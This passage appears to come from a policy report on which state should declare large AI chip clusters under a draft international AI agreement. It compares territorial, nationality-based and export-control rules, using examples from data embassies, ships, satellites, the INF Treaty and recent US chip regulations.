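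Disputed territory is also a problem. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims the island. A rule based only on territory would give China grounds to declare Taiwan's clusters, even though Chinese officials could not count them. Scher and colleagues would instead encourage Taiwan to declare itself bound by the agreement and open to inspection, much as it already follows the NPT. In effect, the government that controls the territory would declare the clusters there.

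### Bases and embassies

The US naval base at Guantánamo Bay is an extreme example of a state lacking authority over part of its own territory. Under the 1903 lease, Cuba keeps "ultimate sovereignty" while the United States has "complete jurisdiction and control". A treaty that assigned the duty to declare by territory alone would oblige Cuba to declare a cluster on the base, which Cuban officials can't approach. If the treaty assigned the duty by "jurisdiction or control", the United States would have to declare the cluster, although Cuba could still have to declare it too unless the treaty ranked the grounds for assigning the duty.

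Jurisdiction is less clear-cut at most foreign bases. The host state and the visiting forces usually divide authority by agreement, and many of those agreements cover crimes by soldiers in far more detail than computers. The two governments would have to agree on which of them declares a cluster on the base, preferably before anyone builds it.

Embassies look similar, but the law on them is more settled. An embassy is on the host's territory, but the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) bars the host's officials from entering without the head of mission's consent. *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, in the earlier version of the draft, gives three eight-chip H100 servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster, and those would fit in an embassy basement. The host would have to make a declaration it could not check, whereas the state that runs the embassy could declare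 the servers and let inspectors in.

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia keeps copies of government data in a state data center in Luxembourg, in case an attack disables its systems at home. It wanted a treaty to avoid being the first to test in court whether the Vienna Convention protects a server room, according to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. The two states signed one in June 2017. Monaco opened a similar site in Luxembourg in 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

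The common name for these sites, data embassies, is misleading. The memorandum in *Projet de loi* (Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies, 2017) states that the Estonian center is not an embassy in law or diplomacy and that the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. Estonia's protection comes from its agreement with Luxembourg. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency, when the agreement presumes approval. The equipment belongs to Estonia and is immune from legal process. The stored data count as Estonian state archives, which nobody may search or seize.

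Luxembourg keeps some authority over the site. It owns the premises and leases them to Estonia, and its law applies to questions about the agreement that international and European law do not settle. It can presumably still make rules for the site, but it can't send anyone in to enforce them. In the terms of the *Lotus* judgment, it keeps much of its jurisdiction to prescribe but has suspended most of its jurisdiction to enforce.

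Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg exists to store data, so it may never hold a cluster large enough to declare. If it did, Luxembourg would know the floor space and probably the power draw, while Estonia would know which chips were installed. A register entry from Estonia would therefore be more accurate, and inspectors would need Estonia's approval to verify it. Luxembourg could still report that the site exists, which would at least keep it from being left out of both registers.

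### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia has considered offering something like this commercially. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. The draft would create data embassies that host a foreign entity's data, applications and infrastructure under a foreign country's laws, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). One of its three types of hub, the Private Hub, would be a data center that a "Guest Country" alone operates, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025).

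The draft still does not appear to be law. CMS's undated guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, reports that Saudi Arabia has not enacted it. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) does not list it among the new policies and consultations in its July summary.

Access to AI chips was apparently part of the appeal of embassy status. Analysts and industry insiders told Computer Weekly that it could help the kingdom obtain chips that US export controls then kept out. That would make the draft relevant to compute clusters as well as stored data.

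Suppose Saudi Arabia passed the law and also joined an AI treaty. A hub would still be on Saudi territory, even if another country's law governed it. Saudi Arabia also could not use its own law to excuse an incomplete register, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may not rely on its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty.

An agreement with the guest country would be harder to override, because it would also be a treaty. If it promised that Saudi officials would stay out, the kingdom's duty of secrecy to the guest country would conflict with its duty to declare the cluster to the other states. The simplest precaution would be to provide for the register and the inspectors in every hub agreement from the start.

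A Private Hub would also raise the question of control, because a foreign government would run it. The safeguards formula would therefore probably cover that government as well as Saudi Arabia. If a private company instead ran a hub under foreign law, the company's home state would supply the rules but not govern the site, and Saudi Arabia would still have to declare the hub under the territorial principle.

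### Clusters at sea

No state has territory on the high seas, so jurisdiction there depends on the ship's flag. In the *Lotus* case, the court treated a ship on the high seas as if it were part of its flag state's territory. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) now gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction, with a few exceptions. The flag state would therefore have to declare a floating cluster on the high seas. When the ship enters a port, it is also in the coastal state's territory, and the treaty requiring declarations would need to specify whether the duty passes to the coastal state.

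By contrast, a data center on a platform fixed to the seabed within 200 nautical miles of the coast would have a host state, much as one on land does. The convention gives the coastal state exclusive jurisdiction over installations built in that zone for economic purposes.

A ship's flag determines which state must declare a cluster on board, but gives that state very little information about it. Shipowners often register in Panama or Liberia, whose officials may rarely see the ship, and a ship has no grid connection or building permit for them to check. Inspectors would also have difficulty reaching it. Scher and colleagues suggest, as one possible standard, that inspectors be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A boat travelling at 20 knots covers 240 nautical miles in that time, so a ship in mid-ocean would fail the test unless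 a helicopter could reach it. Each voyage might also count as a transfer of chips that needed advance approval. In practice, the draft would probably keep floating clusters in port.

### Clusters in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty (1967) forbids states to claim territory in space. Instead, under Article VIII, the state that has an object on its registry keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. That state would be the natural one to declare a data center in orbit. If several states took part in the launch, a later convention helps decide which one that is.

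Orbital data centers are no longer purely hypothetical, since the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 in November 2025. One chip is far below the draft's threshold, but 17 such satellites would exceed it if laser links let them work on one task. If one state had registered some of them and another state the rest, they would raise the same problem as the cluster that crosses a border.

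Inspectors can't visit a satellite, so orbital clusters would fail the draft's requirement of physical access. The last practical time to count the chips is before launch, and the launch site may be in a different country from the registry. The state of registry could declare the chips while the launch state let inspectors examine them, but this would divide two duties that host declaration on land is meant to keep with one state.

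## Nationality jurisdiction: the company's home state declares

A treaty could instead require the operator's home state to declare the cluster, wherever the chips are. The United States would then declare Microsoft's data centers in the UAE along with those in Virginia. The legal basis is nationality jurisdiction, which the United States also uses to tax citizens who live abroad. Many countries use it to prosecute their nationals for serious crimes committed elsewhere.

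The principle is harder to apply to companies than to people. A person acquires a nationality by birth or naturalization and usually has a passport to prove it. A company is created under a state's law, but its managers, shareholders and machines may all be in other countries. It can also set up new companies of other nationalities, often within days, and run its business through them.

### Three tests of a company's nationality

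Under the incorporation test, a company has the nationality of the state under whose law it incorporated. Officials can check this quickly in a company register. But founders often choose a state for its taxes or its courts, and the company may do no business there.

The seat-of-management test assigns the company to the state where its directors make the main decisions. Most shell companies can't be used to evade it, but a board that meets by video from four countries has no obvious seat. The third test, controlling ownership, assigns the company to the state whose nationals hold most of the shares or votes. It is the hardest to evade with a shell company, but shares change hands, and the chain of owners may run through several countries.

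The tests can assign the same company to very different states. Alibaba runs cloud data centers in several countries. Its directors manage it from China, but its listed parent is a Cayman Islands company, and its shareholders come from many countries. The survey of 775 data center projects classified companies by headquarters and counted Alibaba as Chinese. A treaty that used the parent's place of incorporation would assign Alibaba's foreign clusters to the Cayman Islands, a British territory, and the United Kingdom might have to declare them.

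### The Barcelona Traction judgment

The best-known judgment on company nationality concerned Barcelona Traction, a holding company incorporated in Toronto in 1911. According to the International Court of Justice (1970), the company formed subsidiaries to build a power system in Catalonia, some under Canadian law and others under Spanish law. A Spanish court declared Barcelona Traction bankrupt in 1948. Belgium later sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders who, it argued, held 88% of the capital. One Belgian company, Sidro, had more than 75% of the shares.

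The International Court of Justice described a triangular dispute between Belgium, the shareholders' state; Canada, the state of incorporation; and Spain, whose authorities had allegedly harmed the company. The judges rejected Belgium's claim by 15 votes to 1. The journal article *Barcelona Traction* (2017) explains that they found no general rule that lets a state protect its nationals as shareholders in a foreign company. The right to protect the company belonged to Canada, where it was incorporated and had its registered office. The judges also worried that shareholders' states would bring competing claims and that shares in international companies change hands too often to track.

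The judgment, however, was about diplomatic protection. The International Law Commission's articles on the subject, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006), define this as one state invoking another's responsibility for a wrongful injury to the first state's national. Such a claim is made against a foreign government, whereas a reporting requirement applies to a company. Nothing in the 1970 judgment would have stopped Belgium from ordering Sidro to report what it knew about power stations in Catalonia. The case is therefore good authority on which state a company belongs to, but weak authority on what a shareholder's state may require of the shareholder.

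The commission later kept the incorporation test with one exception. Under Article 9 of the United Nations text, nationality passes to another state if foreigners control the company, it has no substantial business where it was incorporated, and its seat of management and financial control are both in that other state. If the company is managed from one country and financially controlled from another, it keeps the nationality of the state where it was incorporated.

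Not everyone on the commission was comfortable with this. One member, Martti Koskenniemi, called corporate nationality a "rather contentious" issue, according to a United Nations record. Another United Nations record shows that a speaker in a later debate called it an error to rule out dual nationality, since companies often form in one state and keep their registered office in another. Under a declaration rule, a company with dual nationality would have two home states in addition to the host state.

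### The tests applied to H and T

In the earlier example, a company from H owned 60% of a subsidiary in T, which ran a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents there. The table adds two variations. In one, the H company runs the cluster through a branch. In the other, it runs it through a shell company that is incorporated in a third state, P, but does no business there.

| Test | Subsidiary incorporated in T | Branch of the H company | Shell incorporated in P |
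|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | T | H | P |
| Seat of management | T or H, depending on where directors decide | H | H |
| Controlling ownership | H | H, if its own owners are from H | H, on the same condition |
| Article 9 of the commission's draft | T | H | H, if management and financial control are both there |

The subsidiary stays with T under Article 9 because a cluster of that size is clearly substantial business in T, whoever controls it.

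Suppose that only home states declare, and that H's own firms run the 900,000 units in H. Under the incorporation test, H declares 900,000 units and T declares 300,000, the same as under the territorial rule. Under the ownership test, H declares 1 million and T declares 200,000, because the subsidiary's cluster moves into H's register. Both tests give the correct total of 1.2 million.

So a home-state rule based on incorporation would achieve little wherever companies use local subsidiaries. Companies could choose the declaring state by choosing between a branch and a subsidiary, and a host that admitted only local companies, as Turkey does for nuclear plants, would require a subsidiary. Under a rule based on ownership, a share sale might change the declaring state even if the cluster itself stayed the same. For example, if the parent sold a fifth of its 60% stake to a fund in T, it would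 lose its majority and hold 48%.

### Reaching the subsidiary through its parent

H can order the parent company, which is its national under almost any test, to report on the companies the parent controls. H therefore does not have to claim the subsidiary as its own national.

The difference mattered in a Dutch case from 1982. The US government had extended its export rules to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, then refused to deliver seismic sensors that it had sold for use in the Soviet Union. A court in The Hague ordered it to deliver them. The court held that Sensor was Dutch, because it was incorporated and had its seat in the Netherlands, and that the United States could not rely on nationality to regulate it.

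The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, in effect since January 2025, covers certain investments in Chinese technology companies, including AI companies. If an American parent controls a foreign company that makes a notifiable investment, the parent must notify the Treasury. Control means holding more than half of the votes, so H's 60% shareholder would qualify if its shares carried ordinary voting rights.

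This is a better model for company reports than the pipeline rules. The Dutch court objected to an American ban on a Dutch company's sales, whereas a duty to report would leave the subsidiary free to run its cluster as before. The parent could still have difficulty getting the information if the host state's law forbade the subsidiary to disclose it.

### The US proposal of September 2024

The United States came closest to collecting such reports on clusters in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require them. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 had required the department to make companies report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) applied to every "covered U.S. person", which meant citizens, permanent residents, individuals located in the United States and entities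 organized under US law, "including foreign branches".

Under this incorporation test, an American company that acquired a large enough cluster in Abu Dhabi in its own name would have had to report it. The proposal never mentions foreign subsidiaries, and an Emirati subsidiary is not organized under US law. A lawyer could argue that the parent "develops" a cluster when its subsidiary builds one, and the proposal doesn't rule out that reading. But an agency that wants to cover subsidiaries can do so explicitly, as the Treasury did. In the example of H and T, the proposal would have covered the branch but probably not the subsidiary.

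The size threshold was also very high. A cluster counted only if its machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second and the cluster as a whole had a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. Companies had to calculate this maximum without sparsity, a technique that skips some of the arithmetic and raises a chip's advertised speed.

At the 16-bit rate in the November 2025 draft agreement, 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s, over 6,000 times that draft's threshold of 16. The subsidiary's cluster in T would have fallen about 1% short of the proposal's threshold. But the proposal did not specify a precision, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision, which would have put the same cluster far above the threshold. Microsoft's installed and licensed chips in the UAE would have been too few even if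 it had networked them all. The full gigawatt planned for Stargate UAE would have exceeded the threshold many times over, even at 16-bit precision. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters or for AI models.

Companies would have notified the department by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 of activities planned for the following six months. The department would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The November draft requires a new state register at least every 90 days, so the two schedules nearly match. However, answers that took the full 30 days would reach the register late.

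The reports would have needed two changes before a government could turn them into declarations. Every topic that the Federal Register text required the department to ask about concerned models, such as how a company secures them and tests their safety. The department could have asked where a cluster was located, as the executive order called for, but the rule did not require it.

The other obstacle was confidentiality. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defense. The act bars the government from disclosing this information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. The United States would presumably have needed that determination, or a new statute, before it could send the reports to a treaty body.

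No company ever had to file a report under the Commerce Department's proposed rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule, and the department does not appear to have revived it. The department did gather some information through a one-time mandatory survey of AI developers in January 2024.

### US bills of 2025 and 2026

None of the main AI bills introduced in Congress since then appears to require US companies to report the clusters they run abroad. The broadest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would bar any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying an AI system with any of several dangerous traits.

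American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The phrase "No person" alone might therefore not reach a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi, even though it states no geographic limit. The ban on funding could matter more, because a parent that pays for a prohibited system from its American headquarters is acting within the United States, even if the chips are abroad.

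For the rest of the world, the sponsors rely mainly on diplomacy and trade. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office lists international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, but doesn't mention reports on clusters. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would work with the State Department on the agreements. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) says companies that build or sell AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations would eventually need a charter from this department. Congress could make reporting foreign clusters a condition of the charter.

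An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), does contain a kind of inventory. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. The definition combines sites that belong to companies under common control, the sort of wording the Commerce proposal lacked. But the bill does not mention American-owned sites abroad, and the problems it addresses, such as local noise and state subsidies, are domestic. The reports would cover water and electricity use but would not have to list chips.

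Two U.S. bills address AI activity abroad more directly. The Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would prohibit "United States persons" from advancing AI capabilities within China. It uses nationality jurisdiction, but for a ban aimed at one country. The *AI Sovereignty Act* (2025), as summarized by congress.wiki, would have the Commerce Department study which countries are receiving critical AI work from the United States and report within 240 days. The study might locate some clusters once without keeping the list current.

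According to BillTrack50, an April 2026 Senate bill on chip exports would exempt "trusted United States persons" from some licensing if they met ownership and security conditions. The bill would use a company's nationality to decide who may export chips more freely. Export licenses can require reports about chips abroad, but their legal authority comes mainly from the chip's American origin, so they would apply to a foreign buyer too.

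### What the CLOUD Act adds

Congress has dealt with a similar problem for data. In 2013 US investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the law did not cover data held abroad. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" even if the data are outside the United States.

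Control of records is a useful test for a declaration rule. In American litigation, a parent can be found to control a subsidiary's records if it has a legal right to them, and some courts also ask whether it could obtain them in practice. H could apply this test to its 60% shareholder and demand the chips' serial numbers without first deciding the subsidiary's nationality. The result is less certain for a joint operation such as the AI Zone in Riyadh, where AWS may have some of the records and Humain the rest.

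The CLOUD Act is a narrow precedent. It requires providers to answer warrants and other legal orders about particular customers, but creates no standing duty to report. It covers communications and customer records, not lists of a company's own servers. It also applies to foreign providers over which US courts have jurisdiction, so it does not depend on nationality. If every party to an AI treaty copied that feature, a cloud company with offices in thirty countries could have to file thirty reports on the same cluster. Drafters could borrow the Act's control test but would have to limit it to one home state.

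### Whether the parent has the records

One argument for home-state declaration is that the company already has the records. A large cloud company has to know what is in each data hall to run it, and Microsoft has published the number of chips it had in the UAE. The home state can ask for this information at the company's headquarters, in a format it already uses for the company's domestic clusters, whereas a host state with one foreign data center would have to design a reporting system for it.

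A parent that mostly invests is less likely to have an inventory of its subsidiary's servers. A 60% shareholder normally includes the subsidiary in its group accounts, but those show what the servers cost, not where each one is. Unless the shareholder also runs the cluster, somebody in T has to compile the inventory. A treaty could solve this by requiring parents to obtain and keep the list, which would place some burden on investors who now leave such details to local managers.

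Headquarters' records also depend on accurate reports from the site. If a manager in T installs 5,000 extra chips and hides them from the parent, H's declaration will be wrong even if the parent answers honestly. T's customs officers or grid company might notice the extra chips.

### Whether the home state can punish the parent

A home state can fine the parent company, prosecute its executives, and exclude it from government contracts. This is an advantage when the host state depends on the investment and hesitates to punish the investor.

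How much it deters companies depends on the penalty. Under the Defense Production Act, a willful failure to provide required information carries a fine of up to $10,000, a prison term of up to one year, or both. The fine is trivial next to a cluster that costs billions of dollars, though an executive would take the prison term seriously. A treaty would probably need fines that rise with the size of the undeclared cluster.

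The home state also has to want accurate declarations. A government that hopes to conceal some of its companies' capacity has no reason to punish them for helping to hide it. The host state may be more willing to punish them and, unlike the home state, it can seize the chips.

### Whether the duty lasts when chips move

Suppose the subsidiary ships 40,000 of its 100,000 H100-equivalents from T to a third state, U. Under a territorial rule, T removes them from its register and U has to add them. If U is slow to add them, or is not a party, they appear in no register. Under a home-state rule based on control, they stay in H's register and only the address changes.

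That continuity ends when the company sells its clusters. If the H parent sold its whole stake in the subsidiary to a company from U, H would no longer have to declare the cluster, even though the cluster had not moved. Under the territorial rule, T would still have to declare it after the sale, because T remains the host.

Whether relocation or a change of ownership is the bigger problem probably depends on the cluster's size. Moving 100,000 chips means dismantling racks and cooling systems and finding another site with enough power, whereas shares can change hands in a day. Sales and restructurings may therefore be the bigger problem for the largest clusters, and the territorial rule is more stable for them. A few servers fit in a truck, so home declaration is more useful for small sites, provided that the company keeps proper records of them.

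### Missiles in allied countries

The main objection to home declaration is that the home state, even with perfect records, cannot open a site abroad to inspectors. Arms control negotiators solved a version of this problem in 1987. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and many of the American missiles were at bases in Western Europe.

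The United States, rather than the host countries, declared the American missiles and launchers based abroad. A memorandum attached to the treaty listed each side's missiles and launchers by location, including those abroad, and the two governments had to update the data every six months.

Soviet inspectors had to enter countries that were not parties to the treaty, so on December 11, 1987, three days after the signing, the United States concluded an agreement with Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and West Germany. In it, the five European countries accepted inspections on their territory. The Soviet Union made a similar arrangement with Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Inspections began in July 1988, and the treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2019.

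The same division would work in principle for H and T, with H declaring the 100,000 units and T admitting the inspectors under a separate agreement. The INF negotiators showed that a state can declare items located on another state's territory, but they still needed the consent of seven host countries.

But the missiles belonged to the state that declared them. American soldiers guarded them, so the US government could count them without asking a company. If a host country had refused to admit inspectors, the government could have ordered the missiles home. It has no such direct control over Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi, so it would need a law requiring Microsoft to report them and another legal power to make Microsoft withdraw them.

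The INF Treaty didn't cover every missile that depended on American support. West Germany owned 72 Pershing 1a missiles, and the United States kept the nuclear warheads for them. The treaty left these missiles out because they belonged to a third country, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised separately to dismantle them. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE and OpenAI and Oracle run them, the cluster looks more like the German missiles than the American ones.

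There were also few hosts, and the negotiators knew which countries they were before signing. The western hosts were allies that already had American forces stationed there. AI companies can build in a new country every year, and a host with no experience of arms inspections may take longer than three days to agree to them. One remedy would be to forbid a party's companies from opening a large cluster in any country that has not already accepted inspections. The home state could enforce that rule against the parent company at its headquarters, and a country that wanted the data center would have a reason to agree to inspections.

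## Export controls: jurisdiction that follows the chip

Humain's expansion with Nvidia will probably be in Saudi Arabia, with a Saudi owner and operator, so neither territory nor nationality would give the United States any part in declaring it. But the US government has authority over the Nvidia chips inside, because American export controls continue to apply to certain goods after they leave the country, whoever owns them. These controls are existing law, but the November 2025 draft agreement doesn't use them to decide who declares a cluster.

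### Re-exports and the foreign direct product rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Its regulations cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers that change an item's user or use within a foreign country. If the subsidiary in T shipped 40,000 Nvidia chips to U, that would be a re-export, and it might need BIS's permission even though the shipment never passed through the United States.

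Many of these chips have never been in the United States at all. Nvidia designs them in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. BIS covers such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to some foreign-made goods because of the technology behind them. A seller has to work through three questions:

1. Is the chip powerful enough? BIS multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800 points, and the main control starts at 4,800.
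2. Did the chip come directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose major equipment did? Nearly all advanced chip factories use American machines, so the answer is usually yes even if the designer isn't American.
3. Is the chip going to a country or a company for which BIS requires a license?

If all three answers are yes, a seller in Taiwan needs an American license just as a seller in California would. A separate rule covers foreign-made servers if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of their value, usually 25%.

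Nationality matters again for the third question. BIS guidance of May 2026 applies the license requirement to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, wherever those companies are located (summarized in Wise, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). A Chinese company's data center in Europe would therefore need a license, while a European company's data center nearby might not.

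### What a license can require

BIS can attach conditions to an export license, and the license holder must send those conditions in writing to the companies bound by them. The conditions could require a foreign operator to keep the chips in a named building, report their serial numbers twice a year, and disclose which customers use them. The operator may have no connection to the United States except that it accepted these terms to get the chips.

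BIS can punish a breach by revoking the license or cutting the operator off from American goods. It can also impose a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $8 billion on a $4 billion chip order, which is far more than the Defense Production Act allows. Collecting the fine from a company with no American assets would be difficult, so the more credible threat is probably the loss of spare parts and future chips. BIS can't send inspectors into the building without the host state's consent.

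Each of these reports would cover a licensed shipment, whereas a declaration in a register covers a cluster, which may contain chips from several shipments, some of them unlicensed. Somebody would have to combine the reports and find out which chips the operator had networked together.

### The AI diffusion framework

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have extended chip licensing to nearly the whole world. Egan (2025) called the rule's caps on exports to most countries unprecedented in *Global Compute and National Security*. The framework favored the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, and largely excluded Macau and the countries under arms embargoes. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in a middle group.

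A cloud company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for a general authorization to build data centers in most of the world. In return, it had to distribute its total AI computing power within these limits:

| Location of the computing power | American company | Company from one of the 18 allies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | No minimum |
| United States and the 18 allies together | At least 75% | At least 75% |
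| Any one country in the middle group | At most 7% | At most 7% |

Suppose H was the United States, T was in the middle group, and the parent company ran all 900,000 H100-equivalents in H. The 100,000 in T would have been 10% of the company's total. If the subsidiary's chips counted as the parent's, the company could have kept only about 67,700 of them in T without adding capacity elsewhere.

Companies from the middle group could apply for a narrower authorization, which allowed each up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in a given country by the end of 2027. Buyers without either authorization mostly had to share a national quota of 790 million points, or about 50,000 H100s, for the same period.

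So a company's headquarters determined which limits applied to it, and the location of its chips determined whether it met them. To check the percentages, the Commerce Department would have needed each company's total and the amount in each country. A home state would need nearly the same information for a declaration, plus the individual sites.

The department never had to collect it. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and in July 2026 a senior official told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace it, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS formally repealed the framework in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

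### The change for the UAE in July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS loosened its controls on the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) kept the license requirement for AI chips but exempted a list of approved recipients. The list covers Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Amazon. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. G42, OpenAI and Oracle all are, so Stargate UAE may no longer need licenses for its chips.

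The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two fail to "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list. The rule doesn't define that phrase, as Morgan Lewis points out. If Sheikh Tahnoun controlled a new parent company in Delaware, it would pass an incorporation test but fail an ownership test. If G42 did become a U.S. company, the probable owner of Stargate UAE's chips would have a new home state, even though the chips would stay where they are.

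BIS expects the rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year. Even a few licenses can cover a great many chips, as Microsoft's did in 2025.

Even with fewer applications, BIS expects no change in export filings or in the records that companies must keep for five years. It explains in the Federal Register that shipments under licenses and license exceptions still require both. Chips for the approved companies need neither a license nor an exception, so this explanation doesn't quite cover them.

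Other rules fill part of the gap. Exporters must file a notice for most shipments worth more than $2,500 that leave the United States, licensed or not. The notice lists the recipient, quantity and value at the time of shipment, and it isn't updated if the chips move later. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi don't require one. Companies must also keep records for five years, but BIS sees them only if it asks.

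The US government therefore no longer receives an application describing each project in advance, and it has lost the chance to attach reporting conditions. The approved list does not require companies to report where the chips are or who uses them. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, and the companies may have made private commitments. But *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States got in return. Based on the published terms, the change probably leaves the US government knowing less about chips in the UAE.

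### Reports in exchange for an exemption

BIS took a different approach in its November rule, which requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but only if someone reports on the shipments. The exporter, re-exporter or transferor must do this, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The data center's operator doesn't have to report unless it has one of those roles. BIS could have asked for similar reports in the UAE in July.

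The November rule also covers how operators use the chips. Data centers abroad may need a license if they rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points, or about 760 H100s. Data centers already above it have until February 17, 2027 to comply. Operators now have to investigate who owns their customers, and a host state could ask for the same information. The approved companies in the UAE probably have to investigate their customers too, because their exemption doesn't override controls on end use.

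### Duties to verify where chips are

American law does not yet generally require anyone to verify an AI chip's location after export, but the Chip Security Act would. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress passes a defense bill every year, so the act has a good chance of becoming law, but it had not done so as of December 4.

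The Chip Security Act's usefulness for declarations would depend on its final wording. The House version of August 2025 required a security mechanism permitting "location verification" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires a mechanism that can show whether a chip has been illegally diverted to "destinations of concern". A mechanism could meet the March 2026 requirement for a chip in Riyadh without showing which building the chip was in.

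The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and on-site audits are one option. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that the audits would be "periodic" instead of random, so an operator could hide chips before the auditors came. This worry is more reasonable for a few servers than for 100,000 chips, which an operator could not move in a weekend. Another option, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would let an American company periodically certify that it could account for all its chips, which would come close to a company report.

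A third option is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is within a certain distance. An operator can delay the answer but can't speed it up. The think tank CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That accuracy is usually enough to identify a country, but it might not distinguish a data center in Singapore from one in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, and it can't identify a building.

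Nvidia is moving ahead of Congress. On November 30 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). But the requirement is Nvidia's own condition of sale. It has no announced start date, and Nvidia could drop it without asking any government.

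### Other states' objections

The legal argument over such controls predates AI chips. During the pipeline dispute of 1982, which led to the Dutch judgment on Sensor, the European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that the United States could not claim authority over people abroad merely because they held American goods.

The best American argument for jurisdiction over chips abroad is that the buyer agreed to the conditions. This argument works fairly well for an operator that signed them to obtain a license. It is weaker for a company that buys a Taiwanese-made chip from a third party and has never dealt with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The United States can also appeal to national security, but other governments may judge the threat differently.

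China rejects the claim. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or make them. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the warning might be breaking Chinese law. Five months later China announced a similar rule for foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% by value of certain Chinese rare earths, but suspended it within weeks.

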